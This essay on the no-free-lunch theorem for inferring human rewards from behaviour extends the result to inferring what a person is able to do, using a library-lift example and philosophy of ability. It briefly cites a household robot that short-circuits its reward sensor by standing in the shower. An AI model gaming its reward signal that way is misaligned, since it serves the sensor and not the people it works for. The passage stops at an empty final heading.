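# Can what a person is able to do be inferred from what they do? The no-free-lunch result for rewards and its counterpart for human capabilities

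## The question and the no-free-lunch result for rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine receives a reward and searches for behaviour that earns more of it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, because any reward fits any behaviour under some account of how the person plans. They also noted that little had been written about inferring an agent's reasoning capabilities. A related question is whether behaviour can reveal what a person is *able* to do. Someone who never does something may be unable to, but they may also be uninterested or mistaken.

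Ana goes to the library most days and always takes the lift to the third-floor reading room. She may be unable to climb the stairs, or she may be able to but prefer not to. She may also believe, wrongly, that the stairs are closed, because a closure sign went up in March and nobody told her when it came down. A friend who wants to help her needs to know which explanation is right. If she cannot climb the stairs, a broken lift keeps her out of the reading room, whereas if she just prefers the lift, it is only an annoyance. If she thinks the stairs are closed, the friend can tell her they are open.

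Ana's *policy* is the rule that gives the action she takes in each situation, including situations that may never come up, such as the lift breaking down or someone betting her a hundred euros that she won't walk. Nobody could record all of that, but Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows the whole policy, so that any difficulty in inferring her rewards cannot be due to a lack of data.

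A *reward function* describes numerically what Ana wants by scoring each action in each situation (between −1 and 1 in the paper's set-up). A *planner* is the function that turns any reward she might have into the policy she would then follow, with all her skill and mistakes. It is therefore partly a claim about what she would do if she wanted things she does not in fact want. A planner p and a reward R form a *compatible pair* when they produce the observed policy π, that is, when p(R) = π. Something is *unidentifiable* from a given kind of data if no amount of that data would determine it.

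The stories about Ana can be written as compatible pairs. If she is unwilling, her reward is higher for the lift than for the stairs, and her planner is sound. If she is mistaken, her reward is higher for the stairs, but her planner leaves out any route she believes is closed. Inability fits less neatly. Her planner may never output the action "climb", or the obstacle may be in the environment, so that "climb" would leave her at the bottom. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the environment, including where each action leads, so this distinction hardly comes up for their purposes.

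### Any reward fits any behaviour

By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

Whatever reward Ana has, even if she loves stairs or cares only about the number of pigeons on the library roof, some planner takes that reward and sends her to the lift every time. The second half of the theorem is that any planner that can produce π does so for some reward. Complete knowledge of Ana's policy therefore excludes no reward, and it excludes only those planners that would never yield this policy under any reward. Assigning probabilities to the candidates does not solve the problem, because calculating how likely her policy is under a given reward requires averaging over planners, weighted by their prior probabilities, and the policy does not supply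 those weights.

Armstrong and Mindermann single out three compatible pairs that anyone can build mechanically from a policy. They call them degenerate.

One pairs the *indifferent planner*, the constant planner from the proof, with a reward of zero everywhere. On this account, Ana takes the lift without wanting anything. An assistant that believed this would conclude that it could brick up the lift shaft without harming her.

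Another uses the *greedy planner*, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward paired with it is 1 for the action Ana's policy prescribes in each situation and 0 for any other action. Under this interpretation, she always wants to do exactly what she does, so she never makes a mistake. If she walks past an open staircase because of a sign that was taken down months ago, she wanted to walk past it. An assistant that used this reward to act on her behalf would copy her habits exactly, including those that are really mistakes.

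The last pair comes from negating both the planner and the reward in the greedy pair. The negative of a planner p is the planner that treats every reward R as p would treat −R, so the anti-greedy planner picks the action with the *lowest* immediate reward. The negated reward is −1 for whatever Ana does and 0 for anything else. The two minus signs cancel, so she still takes the lift. But on this account she always chooses the worst action available and loses a point at every step. An assistant built to help her would therefore, if it used this account, choose any action except the one she takes.

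All three of these views predict Ana's behaviour perfectly, so it gives no reason to reject them, even though nobody would seriously hold any of them.

### Why watching Ana in more places does not help

Specialists already knew of milder ambiguities in rewards. Doubling every score, or adding five to each, doesn't change which action is best, and it is harmless because Ana's order of preference stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a subtler case. Even if the observer knows that the planner is "soft-optimal", meaning that it picks better actions with exponentially higher probability, behaviour fixes the reward only up to a term of the form Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]. Here s is the present situation, s′ the next one, γ the discount on later rewards and Φ any bounded function of the situation. Along any route these additions cancel, apart from the first, which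 is the same for every route, so they never affect a choice between routes.

Observing the person in varied environments helps with this kind of ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a 2022 proof that a reward learned in several environments transfers to new ones if the tables of where each action leads are linearly independent across the original environments. This holds even though parts of the reward remain undetermined. Because the observer knows how the person plans, seeing the same planner under new constraints in each environment narrows down the reward a little further.

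That advantage disappears when the planner is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann state this in their abstract, and the reason follows from their definitions. If a researcher follows Ana through forty buildings and includes the building's name in the description of each situation, the forty buildings become one large environment, with one policy covering it. Theorem 1 then applies to that policy exactly as it applied to the library. In each building the researcher learns more about what Ana does, but how she plans there is a new unknown. It would be sensible enough to assume that she plans the same way everywhere, but that is an assumption about her planner that the observations from the forty buildings don't establish.

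### What the ignorance can cost

A second result largely rules out finding a policy that does tolerably well on every hypothesis about Ana's reward, which would have let the assistant help her without knowing that reward exactly. The result concerns *regret*, the difference between the total reward that the best possible policy would have earned and the total that the assistant's policy earns. Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

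The argument compares a reward with its negative. Let R be the reward with the widest gap between the best attainable total, M, and the worst, m, so that M − m is the largest possible regret. If the assistant's policy earns g under R, its regret is M − g. Under −R, the same policy earns −g and the best attainable total is −m, so its regret is g − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of that or more. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with everything Ana has ever done.

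Suppose the assistant can send Ana up by lift or by stairs, and she gains 1 point from the route she likes and loses 1 from the other. The largest possible regret is 2. Always choosing the lift gives a regret of 0 if she likes the lift and 2 if she likes the stairs. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 either way, which is half the maximum. Even with perfect knowledge of her policy, the assistant can't guarantee a lower expected regret than it would get by tossing a coin.

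The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that observe their own reward through a faulty sensor. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers maximum reward. The robot may suspect that this reward is false and bake cakes instead, but it can't rule out that the cake reward is the false one. Armstrong and Mindermann's version replaces the faulty sensor reading with Ana's behaviour, which is a distorted signal of what she wants. The bound applies to the worst case. An assistant with well-founded beliefs about which rewards are likely could do much better on average, but it would have to get those beliefs from something other than the policy.

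The result can look like a trick, because if a "planner" can be any function at all, then any reward can obviously be made to fit the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call their own proof trivial. Everitt and colleagues call theirs "not surprising", because allowing every kind of corruption removes the link between the observed reward and the true one. A referee for NeurIPS (2018), the machine-learning conference that accepted Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, saw little novelty in the theorem even after reading their reply, and advised them to stress their results on simplicity instead.

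"No free lunch" is the usual name for theorems showing that no method beats any other until somebody makes assumptions. Practitioners rarely worry about them, because a preference for simple hypotheses, which is a weak and widely shared assumption, is normally enough. Theorem 1 would be a curiosity if that preference were enough here, but it isn't. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, complains that readers keep mistaking the paper for either one more irrelevant theorem of that family or a radical scepticism on which nobody can know anything. An observer who knows Ana's policy can predict her perfectly without splitting it into a planner and a reward. The split becomes necessary when somebody wants to act for her, because they then need to know which parts of her conduct to serve and which to correct.

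### Why a preference for simple explanations fails too

The usual formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Applying Occam's razor to Ana therefore means preferring the compatible pair with the shortest program.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could rig a language so that the right answer about Ana has the code "0" and every rival answer takes a million digits. To exclude such languages, Armstrong and Mindermann define a language as *c-reasonable* if none of four conversions ever lengthens the shortest program by more than c. Three of the conversions each turn a compatible pair into a different one of the three degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses the signs of both its planner and its reward. The conversions consist of small steps, such as running the planner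 on the reward to obtain the policy, wrapping the policy as a constant planner, or adding a loop that picks the highest-scoring action. Each step takes a few lines in most ordinary languages.

Proposition 7 follows because converting the simplest pair compatible with Ana's policy into any of the three degenerate pairs lengthens its program by at most c. All three are therefore within c of the minimum complexity. Proposition 8 concerns the sensible pair, the one people would endorse as a fair account of Ana's wants and weaknesses. Reversing the signs of its planner and its reward gives another compatible pair, in which she wants the exact opposite. The two pairs differ in complexity by at most c.

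Both proofs are sound, but much depends on how "comparable complexity" is defined. The paper gives no figure for c and says only that it should be "intuitively low enough". The NeurIPS referee had wanted upper bounds on the corresponding constant in the submitted version. The size of the constant matters because each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight under the standard simplicity prior, so a difference of ten bits amounts to odds of about a thousand to one. Two pairs of "comparable complexity" may therefore be far from equally probable. This does little to rule out the sign-reversed pair, since nothing in the proposition determines which of the two is shorter. A planner that looks for the lowest cost takes no more code than one that looks for the highest reward, and which of them a given language favours is arbitrary.

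It is only a conjecture that Occam's razor would actually prefer a degenerate pair to the sensible one. Conjecture 9 in the paper states that the complexity of any sensible pair is *not* close to the minimum. The supporting reasons are qualitative. Human error is intricate. In one experiment the paper cites, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair has to specify the size of every such bias in every situation, whereas in the degenerate pairs Ana's errors are nil or, in the anti-greedy case, one point at every step. People also disagree about what counts as an error, across cultures and even with themselves when the order of the questions changes, which suggests that a sensible pair contains choices that the policy does not determine. And after a very long search,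 nobody has found a simple way to infer motives from behaviour.

These reasons don't establish the conjecture. The sensible pair is plausibly complicated, but so is Ana's policy, and the conjecture depends on whether the sensible pair is longer than the *shortest* program that produces that policy. If her brain contains something like wants that are separate from methods, the shortest program might use that separation, and the degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one. A reader's comment on *Learning human preferences*, a companion to Armstrong's 2020 post under the same main title, showed how this could happen using ice hockey, where teams change ends for the second period. If a description of the game separates what a team wants from how it plays, only the goals have to be swapped; otherwise the whole description has to be redone. The reply to the comment said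 that this might or might not hold for people, and that the point deserved empirical work.

The argument about missing information is stronger than the other two. A sensible pair must yield both Ana's policy and a verdict on where she goes wrong. The verdict adds complexity unless it is easy to compute from the policy, and no one has shown whether it is. Even if the conjecture is false, Proposition 8 still holds, and an assistant should not rely on an Occam's razor that can't distinguish what Ana wants from its opposite.

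Changing the measure of simplicity does not obviously help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the indifferent planner remains as simple as before when the measure counts running time as well as length. Their sketch also covers the other two degenerate pairs if planners may read a reward function's code. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then use the indifferent pair in half of the situations and the greedy pair in the other half, dividing the complexity between planner and reward as the rule demands. Rohin Shah was more careful when introducing a less formal version of the argument by Armstrong. He pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique machine learning uses to favour simple models, though he thought it suggestive.

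### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

People still routinely judge one another's motives, and they often agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about what people want and how they err that did not come from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. They call an assumption about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply a *normative assumption*. They compare this to Hume's point that facts about what is do not, by themselves, imply what ought to be.

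Such assumptions can be ordinary. Armstrong's examples include "people are at least weakly rational" and the statement that the anchoring effect in a particular scenario is a bias. For Ana, one might assume that a person who wants to climb, can climb and knows it will take the stairs at least occasionally. Since Ana always takes the lift, this assumption rules out that all three conditions hold for her. It does not help us tell whether she cannot climb, does not want to, or does not know that she can.

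Methods used in practice contain normative assumptions, even if their designers don't call them that. Much of inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and their errors are random. This makes it possible to estimate the reward, up to a trade-off between how strongly a person wants something and how reliably they act on it, but the estimate goes wrong when a person repeats the same error. If Ana walks past the stairs every day because of one false belief, a method based on random errors will count each day as further evidence that she dislikes stairs. Armstrong and Mindermann regard noisy rationality as too strong an assumption and simplicity as too weak, and hope that a modest assumption between the two will be enough.

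It is unclear how modest, and Armstrong describes two possibilities. In the hopeful one, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for an algorithm to learn to tell them apart, and it can then use all of psychology and fiction as information about what people want. In the other, preferences and biases share so much machinery in the brain that no small set of examples is enough to separate them. The algorithm then treats psychology papers like everything else, as more human behaviour that it could have predicted.

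Asking Ana runs into the same difficulty. Her answer, "my knees won't take it", is part of her policy, because it is what she does when somebody asks. Treating it as a report on her knees assumes that she is honest and knows her own limits. That assumption is probably safe for Ana and less safe for a politician explaining a vote. The listener bases that distinction on their own views about people, because the words themselves don't contain it.

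One objection is that researchers can use evidence other than behaviour, such as brain scans and the history of how people came to be as they are. Theorem 1 does not cover this evidence because it concerns policies. An example from Armstrong and Mindermann seems to support the objection. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she wants either to win his money or to charm him by letting him win. She calls his bet, either because her cards make her think she will win and she wants the money, or because Bob's confident manner makes her think she will lose and she wants to. The action is the same either way, but anyone who could see how she reasoned would know which she wanted.

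That works only if the reader can identify what the parts of the procedure stand for. Neurons carry no labels, unlike the variables in a printed program, which might have names such as "probability of winning". *Learning human preferences* separates three levels of access to an agent: its inputs and outputs, its internal algorithm, and the algorithm together with correct labels such as "beliefs" and "preferences". Full access to the algorithm does not determine the labels. One can swap the two labels without changing the wiring diagram. One can also apply them only to small parts that pass signals along and label the rest of the brain "choosing actions", which gives the indifferent planner again. A rule that preferences change more slowly than beliefs would exclude some of these labellings, but someone has to supply that rule. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists identifiability among the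 obstacles to inferring the brain's objectives, and reports that inverse reinforcement learning is currently limited to small problems under assumptions that probably do not hold.

Knowing people's history leaves a similar gap. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a proposal that treats apparent irrationality as a good use of limited thought in the environments where humans evolved, which would give an observer some prior idea of how people plan. They object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly are not. Suppose the observer instead looks at Ana's own history and learns that she fell down a staircase when she was nine. That may well explain why she takes the lift, but it does not settle whether an assistant should respect her fear or help her get over it.

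The objection has some merit, because the theorem does not cover evidence about mechanism or origins, and no one has proved a version that does. Such evidence can be very informative once somebody has specified what a preference would look like inside a brain. But that specification is a normative assumption, which more scanning would not have produced.

### Protecting abilities instead

If it is this hard to establish what people want, a machine meant to help them might do better to protect something else. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose AI agents that protect and extend people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, without ever trying to learn which goals people actually have. They argue for this partly on the grounds that human preferences are "changing and non-identifiable". The work they cite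 for this concerns the milder ambiguity that remains when the planner is known, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would give them a stronger reason. This approach still requires knowledge of what people can do. Heitzig and Potham's machine relies on assumptions about how rational people are, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), a more recent statement of the approach, starts from a given model of how people would act for each goal they might have. That model is very nearly a planner. To fill it in by watching Ana, an observer would have to work out what she would do if she wanted to reach the third floor on foot, and she may never have wanted to in all her months of going to the library.

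## What it means to be able to do something

Someone who asks whether Ana could reach the third floor on foot may want to know whether anything she might do would get her there, whether she would get there if she set out to, or how often she gets there as things stand. Each answer is a probability, and the three can differ widely.

### Best attainable chance, competence and performance

Let g be a goal, such as arriving in the reading room by the stairs within ten minutes of entering the library. Pr(g | π) is the probability that a person who follows policy π in a given environment reaches g. As before, p is her planner and R is the reward she actually has. The reward R_g gives 1 for reaching g and 0 for everything else, so a person with this reward would care only about g.

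- Her *best attainable chance* is V*(g) = max Pr(g | π), where the maximum runs over every policy open to her.
- Her *competence* is C(g) = Pr(g | p(R_g)), the probability that she would reach g if she pursued it with the planner she has.
- Her *performance* is V(g) = Pr(g | p(R)), the probability that she reaches g as she in fact behaves, whatever she is pursuing.

These formulas were derived for this report from Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions, and the figures for the philosophers' examples below were calculated from the formulas. Neither the formulas nor the figures come from a published source.

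Ana's body counts as part of the environment. If her knees would give way on the first landing whatever she did, no policy gets her upstairs and V* is 0. Suppose instead that her knees are sound and that anyone who starts up the stairs arrives in time on nine days out of ten, because on the tenth a school party blocks the landing. The three stories about her then give these values:

| Why Ana takes the lift | V* | C | V |
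|---|---|---|---|
| Her knees would give way | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She prefers the lift | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| She believes the stairs are closed | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0 |

In the last row, Ana slightly prefers to climb, but not enough to ask at the desk. If climbing were all she cared about, she would ask on one day in five, learn that the stairs are open and go up. Her competence is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

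Performance is 0 in every row because she always takes the lift. An observer who knows her policy and the environment can calculate V by working out what the policy leads to, and can calculate V* by comparing all the policies open to her, without knowing anything about her mind. Of the three, only competence depends on what she would do with a goal she may not have. To calculate it, the observer needs to know what her planner would do with R_g, but her policy only shows what the planner does with R.

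Neither competence nor performance can exceed the best attainable chance, but either can exceed the other. In an example from *Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016), John doesn't know that a lift's two buttons, "1" and "B", are wired the wrong way round. If he wants the first floor, he presses "1" and ends up in the basement, so his competence at reaching the first floor is 0, although a policy of pressing "B" would take him there every time. If he wants the basement, he presses "B" and ends up on the first floor, so his performance at reaching the first floor is 1 even though he isn't trying to go there.

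### The conditional analysis

Competence resembles an older idea in philosophy, the *conditional analysis* of ability. It holds that a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abilities*, 2010). David Hume described liberty similarly in 1748, and in 1912 G. E. Moore analysed "can" in terms of what a person would do if they *chose* to. *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) traces how later philosophers moved from choosing to trying, partly because people do many things without first choosing to.

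Kittle quotes Brian O'Shaughnessy's account of trying, on which a person who tries to do something does, for that purpose, whatever she *takes* to be needed. If Ana believes that the stairs are closed, she acts on that belief when she tries, and she may waste her ten minutes looking for another staircase. Competence treats mistakes the same way, because R_g goes through her planner with all the planner's errors intact.

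But the conditional analysis gives only a yes or a no, which causes trouble when a good golfer misses an easy putt. The example goes back to J. L. Austin's 1956 lecture "Ifs and Cans". On a standard theory of conditionals, "he would have holed it if he had tried" is true if, among the possible situations in which he tries, he holes it in the one most like the actual situation. Since he did try, that is the actual situation, in which he missed. The analysis therefore implies that he lacked the ability, whereas most people would say that he could have made the putt and just didn't. A probability avoids this problem. If he holes 95 such putts in a hundred, his competence is 0.95, and one miss doesn't change it.

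Anthony Kenny's darts player has the opposite kind of luck. He is hopeless, but he hits the bull's-eye once in his life. Kenny aimed the example at theories that treat ability as a kind of possibility, since whatever happens must have been possible. It also counts against the conditional analysis, by the same reasoning as for the putt. He tried and hit on that throw, so it is true of that throw that he would hit if he tried. If he hits once in two thousand throws, his competence is 0.0005 before and after the lucky throw. Such luck is also a problem for anyone who uses successes as evidence of ability.

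Kenny's second example uses a pack of cards. He can always draw a card that is either red or black, but he can't draw a red one on request, or a black one. Ability differs from possibility here, because if it is possible that a card is red or black, then at least one of the two colours must be possible. Probabilities are consistent with the example. His competence is 1 at drawing a card of either colour and 0.5 at drawing a red one, so any threshold for "able" between those numbers gives Kenny's verdict.

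The threshold depends on the situation. Mandelkern and colleagues point out that people will truthfully say that the basketball player Stephen Curry can make a difficult three-point shot, even if he misses most shots like it. Ana's friend would want a much higher probability of success before relying on her to get down the stairs in a fire. An observer who has to act on an estimate of someone's ability therefore does better to keep the probability and decide what it is high enough for.

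### When a person cannot bring herself to try

Keith Lehrer's 1968 example is harder, and replacing the yes-or-no answer with a probability doesn't solve it. Somebody offers him a bowl of sweets, some of them small, round and red. He has a pathological aversion to the red ones, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood, and he can't bring himself to choose one. If he did choose one, he would take it without difficulty. The conditional analysis therefore implies that he is able to take a red sweet, even though he can't touch one. Mandelkern and colleagues mention a starker variant, about a man in a coma. He would have to be conscious to try to take a walk, so if he tried he would succeed, and the analysis implies that he is able to walk.

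Competence has a version of the same problem, because its formula leaves open whether an aversion belongs to the reward or to the planner. Suppose Ana is terrified of stairs. One observer puts the terror into her reward, as a penalty for stairs that outweighs anything she could gain at the top. To work out her competence, this observer replaces the whole reward with R_g, which removes the penalty, so Ana climbs and C is 0.9. Another observer puts the terror into her planner, which subtracts the same penalty from whatever reward it receives before it picks an action. Replacing the reward leaves that penalty in place, so Ana stays at the bottom and C is 0. Both observers subtract the penalty once when they predict what Ana does, so they predict the same policy, including her refusal of a hundred-euro bet, even though they disagree about what she is able to do.

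One response, which Rogers Albritton suggested, is to distinguish psychological from non-psychological ability and apply the conditional analysis only to the non-psychological kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include both. That objection is fair as a point about what the word means, but the distinction may still be useful to someone who wants to help Ana, because a handrail doesn't help someone who can't bring herself to approach the stairs. The same question arises for real people with addictions or some mental illnesses.

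### Repairs to the conditional analysis

Donald Davidson thought the problem was the word "try", since one can always ask whether the person *can* try. He proposed instead that a person can do something if they would do it given beliefs and desires that made it reasonable. But Lehrer's phobic cannot desire a red sweet, so the new condition still leaves out his inability, which is now an inability to have the desire.

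Roderick Chisholm kept the conditional but also required that nothing already makes it causally impossible for the person to try. Kittle tests this with the example of Kasumi, who at 1:00 is deciding whether to go cycling or read a novel. There is a 0.01% chance that someone will call at 1:05 to say she has won a car in a draw she doesn't know she entered. Nobody calls. If she had tried to claim the car at 1:06, she would have got it, and nothing ruled out her trying until the time for the call had passed. Chisholm's account therefore implies that claiming the car was within her power, but Kittle says it was merely possible.

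On Mandelkern and colleagues' *act conditional analysis*, a person can do something if some action is practically available to her and she would do the thing if she tried that action. The action she tries may be quite different from the thing itself. For example, David would breathe oddly if he tried to breathe normally for the next five minutes, but he can still do it, because he would breathe normally if he tried to get on with writing a paper. Similarly, a golfer whose ball is carried off course by a freak gust could have made the shot, because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree.

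The account depends mostly on what "practically available" means. Roughly, an action is available if the person could reasonably decide on it as a way to reach the goal, or to avoid reaching it, and knows that it is such a way. Taking a red sweet is not available to a man so phobic that he can't seriously consider it, so the account correctly implies that he can't take one.

Mandelkern and colleagues illustrate the need for knowledge with Lizzie, who may press one of a hundred buttons. One button wins a prize, but she doesn't know which. If it is the seventh, a bystander who knows this can truly say "Lizzie can win, she just has to press the seventh button." But when the crew of a falling aeroplane asks whether anybody can turn on the autopilot, a passenger who would have to guess among a hundred buttons should not answer "I can". Mandelkern and colleagues call the bystander's reading of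 "can" objective and the crew's subjective. The objective reading matches best attainable chance fairly well, and the subjective reading matches competence fairly well. Lizzie's best attainable chance is 1, because "press the seventh button" is a policy open to her, and her competence is 0.01 if she picks at random.

Kittle objects that a person can have a phobia without knowing it. A man with such a phobia might sensibly decide to take a red sweet and then find that he can't reach for it. Taking the sweet still meets the conditions for being an available action, and he would still succeed if he tried, so the account implies that he is able to take it. Mandelkern and colleagues say that they aim to elucidate talk of ability, not to reduce it to something else. That answers a charge of circularity, but not the objection that their account gets this case wrong. Unrecognised phobias also matter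 outside philosophy, because Ana could be sincere and well informed and still be wrong about whether she could bring herself to climb.

Another family of repairs compares abilities to the dispositions of objects. A crystal glass stuffed with packaging is still fragile, but the packaging masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when struck. Michael Fara similarly holds that a person has an ability if she is *disposed* to succeed when she tries, even if something would stop her on this occasion. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, argue that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that if an obstacle would stop her from doing something, and neither the obstacle's presence nor its effect is up to her, then there is an ordinary sense in which she is unable to do it.

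### General and specific ability

Defenders of the dispositional view can answer Clarke by distinguishing two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player who stands at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific ability* to serve. When she is miles from any court without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but keeps the *general ability* her training gave her. In an example of Ann Whittle's that Kittle repeats, Ben, an excellent swimmer, is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben has the general ability to swim but not the specific one, and only the specific one bears on whether anybody should blame him. Austin noticed that "can" may also refer to the opportunity alone, as when someone says that a player could have smashed that lob if he had been any good at the smash.

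The distinction between general and specific ability also lets a defender of the conditional analysis answer the objection about the missed putt. The defender can say that the analysis covers only specific ability, and that the golfer lacked the specific ability to hole that putt at that moment but kept his general ability to hole putts of that kind. This reply doesn't answer Lehrer's objection about the person with a phobia.

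General ability can be understood in terms of success across many situations, and Jaster (2020) defends an account of this kind in *Agents' Abilities*. In a simplified version, a person is able to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. Mandelkern and colleagues similarly treat general ability as having the specific ability in enough normal situations.

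In the notation above, such an account amounts to averaging competence over situations:

C̄(g) = Σ w(s) C_s(g)

Here C_s(g) is the person's competence in situation s, and w(s) is the weight of that situation, with the weights adding up to 1. Suppose the cleaners close the stairs one day in ten in the example where Ana prefers the lift. Her competence is 0 on those days and still 0.9 when the stairs are open, so it averages 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 over all days. Whether to include the cleaning days depends on the purpose. Someone planning how Ana will get upstairs next month would include them, whereas a physiotherapist would leave them out.

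Kittle objects to the appeal to normality in *Agentive Modals* because there may be no set of normal situations to average over. Mary can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to heavy metal. Marty can do it only to classical music. Neither can do it in silence or with both kinds playing at once. If metal, classical music and silence get equal weight, Mary and Marty each average one third, yet people would readily say that both can memorise a pack of cards. Choosing the conditions to suit each person gives both a perfect score, but almost anyone can do almost anything under conditions chosen to suit them. The same question arises for the word "relevant" in Jaster's formula. The objection doesn't affect C_s(g) for any particular situation s, but it shows that the observer must also choose the weights, because the person's behaviour doesn't determine them.

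### Fasting and starving

Two people can behave the same way and differ in what they are able to do. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, one person fasts and another starves. Both eat equally little, but only the one who fasts could eat more. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen’s Capability Approach*, Sen holds that their nutritional state may be the same but that it still matters that the one who fasts has chosen not to eat. He therefore wants any assessment of how people are doing to cover both what they achieve, which he calls their functionings, and their effective freedom to achieve it, which he calls capability. *entitlements and capabilities* (2021) likewise distinguishes fasting from starving by the *ability* to be adequately nourished, since nourishment alone doesn't separate them.

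Suppose the goal is to eat enough today. For the person who fasts, the best attainable chance and competence are both 1, but performance is 0. For the person who starves, all three are 0. A record of their meals shows only performance, so we can't use it to tell the two people apart.

Sen's fasting and starving people behave alike only in the situations that actually come up. If each were given a bowl of rice, the starving person would eat and the fasting person would not. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the whole policy, would see that difference. An observer who knew only which of them had food in the house could work out V* and also tell them apart. Sen's pair is therefore easy to distinguish for anyone who knows more than what they eat.

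A third person is a harder case. She wrongly believes there is nothing to eat in her house because she doesn't know about the tins in the cellar. Her best attainable chance is 1, like that of the person who fasts, and we can't tell them apart by listing what is in the house. But her competence is close to 0 if she would never think of looking in the cellar, however badly she wanted to eat, and had no other way to get food.

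### Inability, unwillingness or error?

The golfer tried, so "unwillingness" doesn't describe his miss. "Error" fits well if his aim and swing could have been different. If his swing and the wind are held fixed, no ball struck that way would have gone in, and it is natural to say that he couldn't have holed *that* one. Whether the darts player's misses show inability also depends on what is held fixed, even though "inability" seems the obvious word. If his unsteady hand counts as part of the environment, like Ana's knees, no policy would do much better and V* is low. If a steadier throw counts as one of the policies open to him, V* is high and his misses are errors.

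If Lizzie presses the wrong button, she is unable to win given what she knows. But given only what her body can do, she has made a mistake, because she could have reached the right button just as easily. The bystander could have prevented the mistake with one sentence.

People also treat their own decisions as fixed. In another example from *Agentive Modals*, Ann invites John to dinner and he replies that he isn't able to come, because he is going to a film. Only his plan stops him. His reply is true if the plan is held fixed, but when Ann tells him to skip the film, she treats the plan as something he can change and his refusal as unwillingness. The person who fasts may say "I can't eat until sunset" in the same way, and a friend who shares her faith would probably not correct her. The starving person's inability depends on holding fixed the price of food and what he has to exchange for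 it, but not on any decision of his own.

"Unable" fits Lehrer's phobic as long as the phobia lasts. It fits less clearly over a year in which he could have treatment, and if he turned the treatment down, some people would start to say "unwilling". All three words could apply to Ana, who is afraid of stairs. She can't make herself climb them today, she may not want to do the weeks of practice that would change that, and she may overestimate how likely she is to fall.

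## Whether the proof carries over to capability

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this can go too far, because failing to reach an achievable goal does not show that the person wanted to fail. It does not show that the person was incapable either. Their theorem is about rewards, and they explain in a footnote that they need the planner only to infer the reward. Someone who wants to know what Ana can do is interested in the planner itself, because her competence at a goal g is C(g) = Pr(g | p(R_g)), the probability that her planner p would get her to g if g were all she cared about.

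A non-exhaustive literature search found no published counterpart theorem for competence. The theorem and proof below, and the calculations about Ana, are therefore derived here from Armstrong and Mindermann's definitions.

### The theorem and its proof

A planner can be any function from rewards to policies. Ana's observed policy π tells us the planner's value only at the reward R she actually has, where p(R) = π. The definition doesn't constrain its value at any other reward. A planner that maps one reward to "take the lift" can map another to "take the stairs" or "sit down in the lobby".

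By the counterpart theorem, for every observed policy π, every goal g and every policy σ that the environment allows, some compatible pair gives C(g) = Pr(g | σ). The proof has four steps.

1. Choose any reward R other than R_g.
2. Define a planner p by setting p(R_g) = σ and p(R′) = π for every other reward R′.
3. Since R is one of those other rewards, p(R) = π, so p and R form a compatible pair.
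4. By the definition of competence, C(g) = Pr(g | p(R_g)) = Pr(g | σ).

In the library, a school party blocks the landing one day in ten. If Ana never tries the stairs, her probability of reaching the reading room that way is 0, and if she always tries them, it is 0.9. Policies of trying them on only some days can give any probability in between. If she always takes the lift, her behaviour is therefore consistent with any competence from 0 to 0.9.

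The environment still limits competence, since no planner can reach a goal with a higher probability than the best available policy does. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives an extreme example, a stone that craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so its best efforts would look the same as random behaviour. It has only one policy, so every compatible pair gives it no competence at getting cheese, though any reward still fits. The counterpart theorem leaves competence undetermined only where different policies reach the goal with different probabilities.

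The original theorem already contains nearly all of this. Its second half implies that any planner that produces π for some reward is compatible with π, and the planner in step 2 meets this condition whatever σ is. But even if the planner is unidentifiable, some facts about it may be settled, such as that it produces π for at least one reward. The extra argument is needed to show that competence is not one of these facts, and it does so because σ can be chosen freely.

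### What the degenerate pairs say about the stairs

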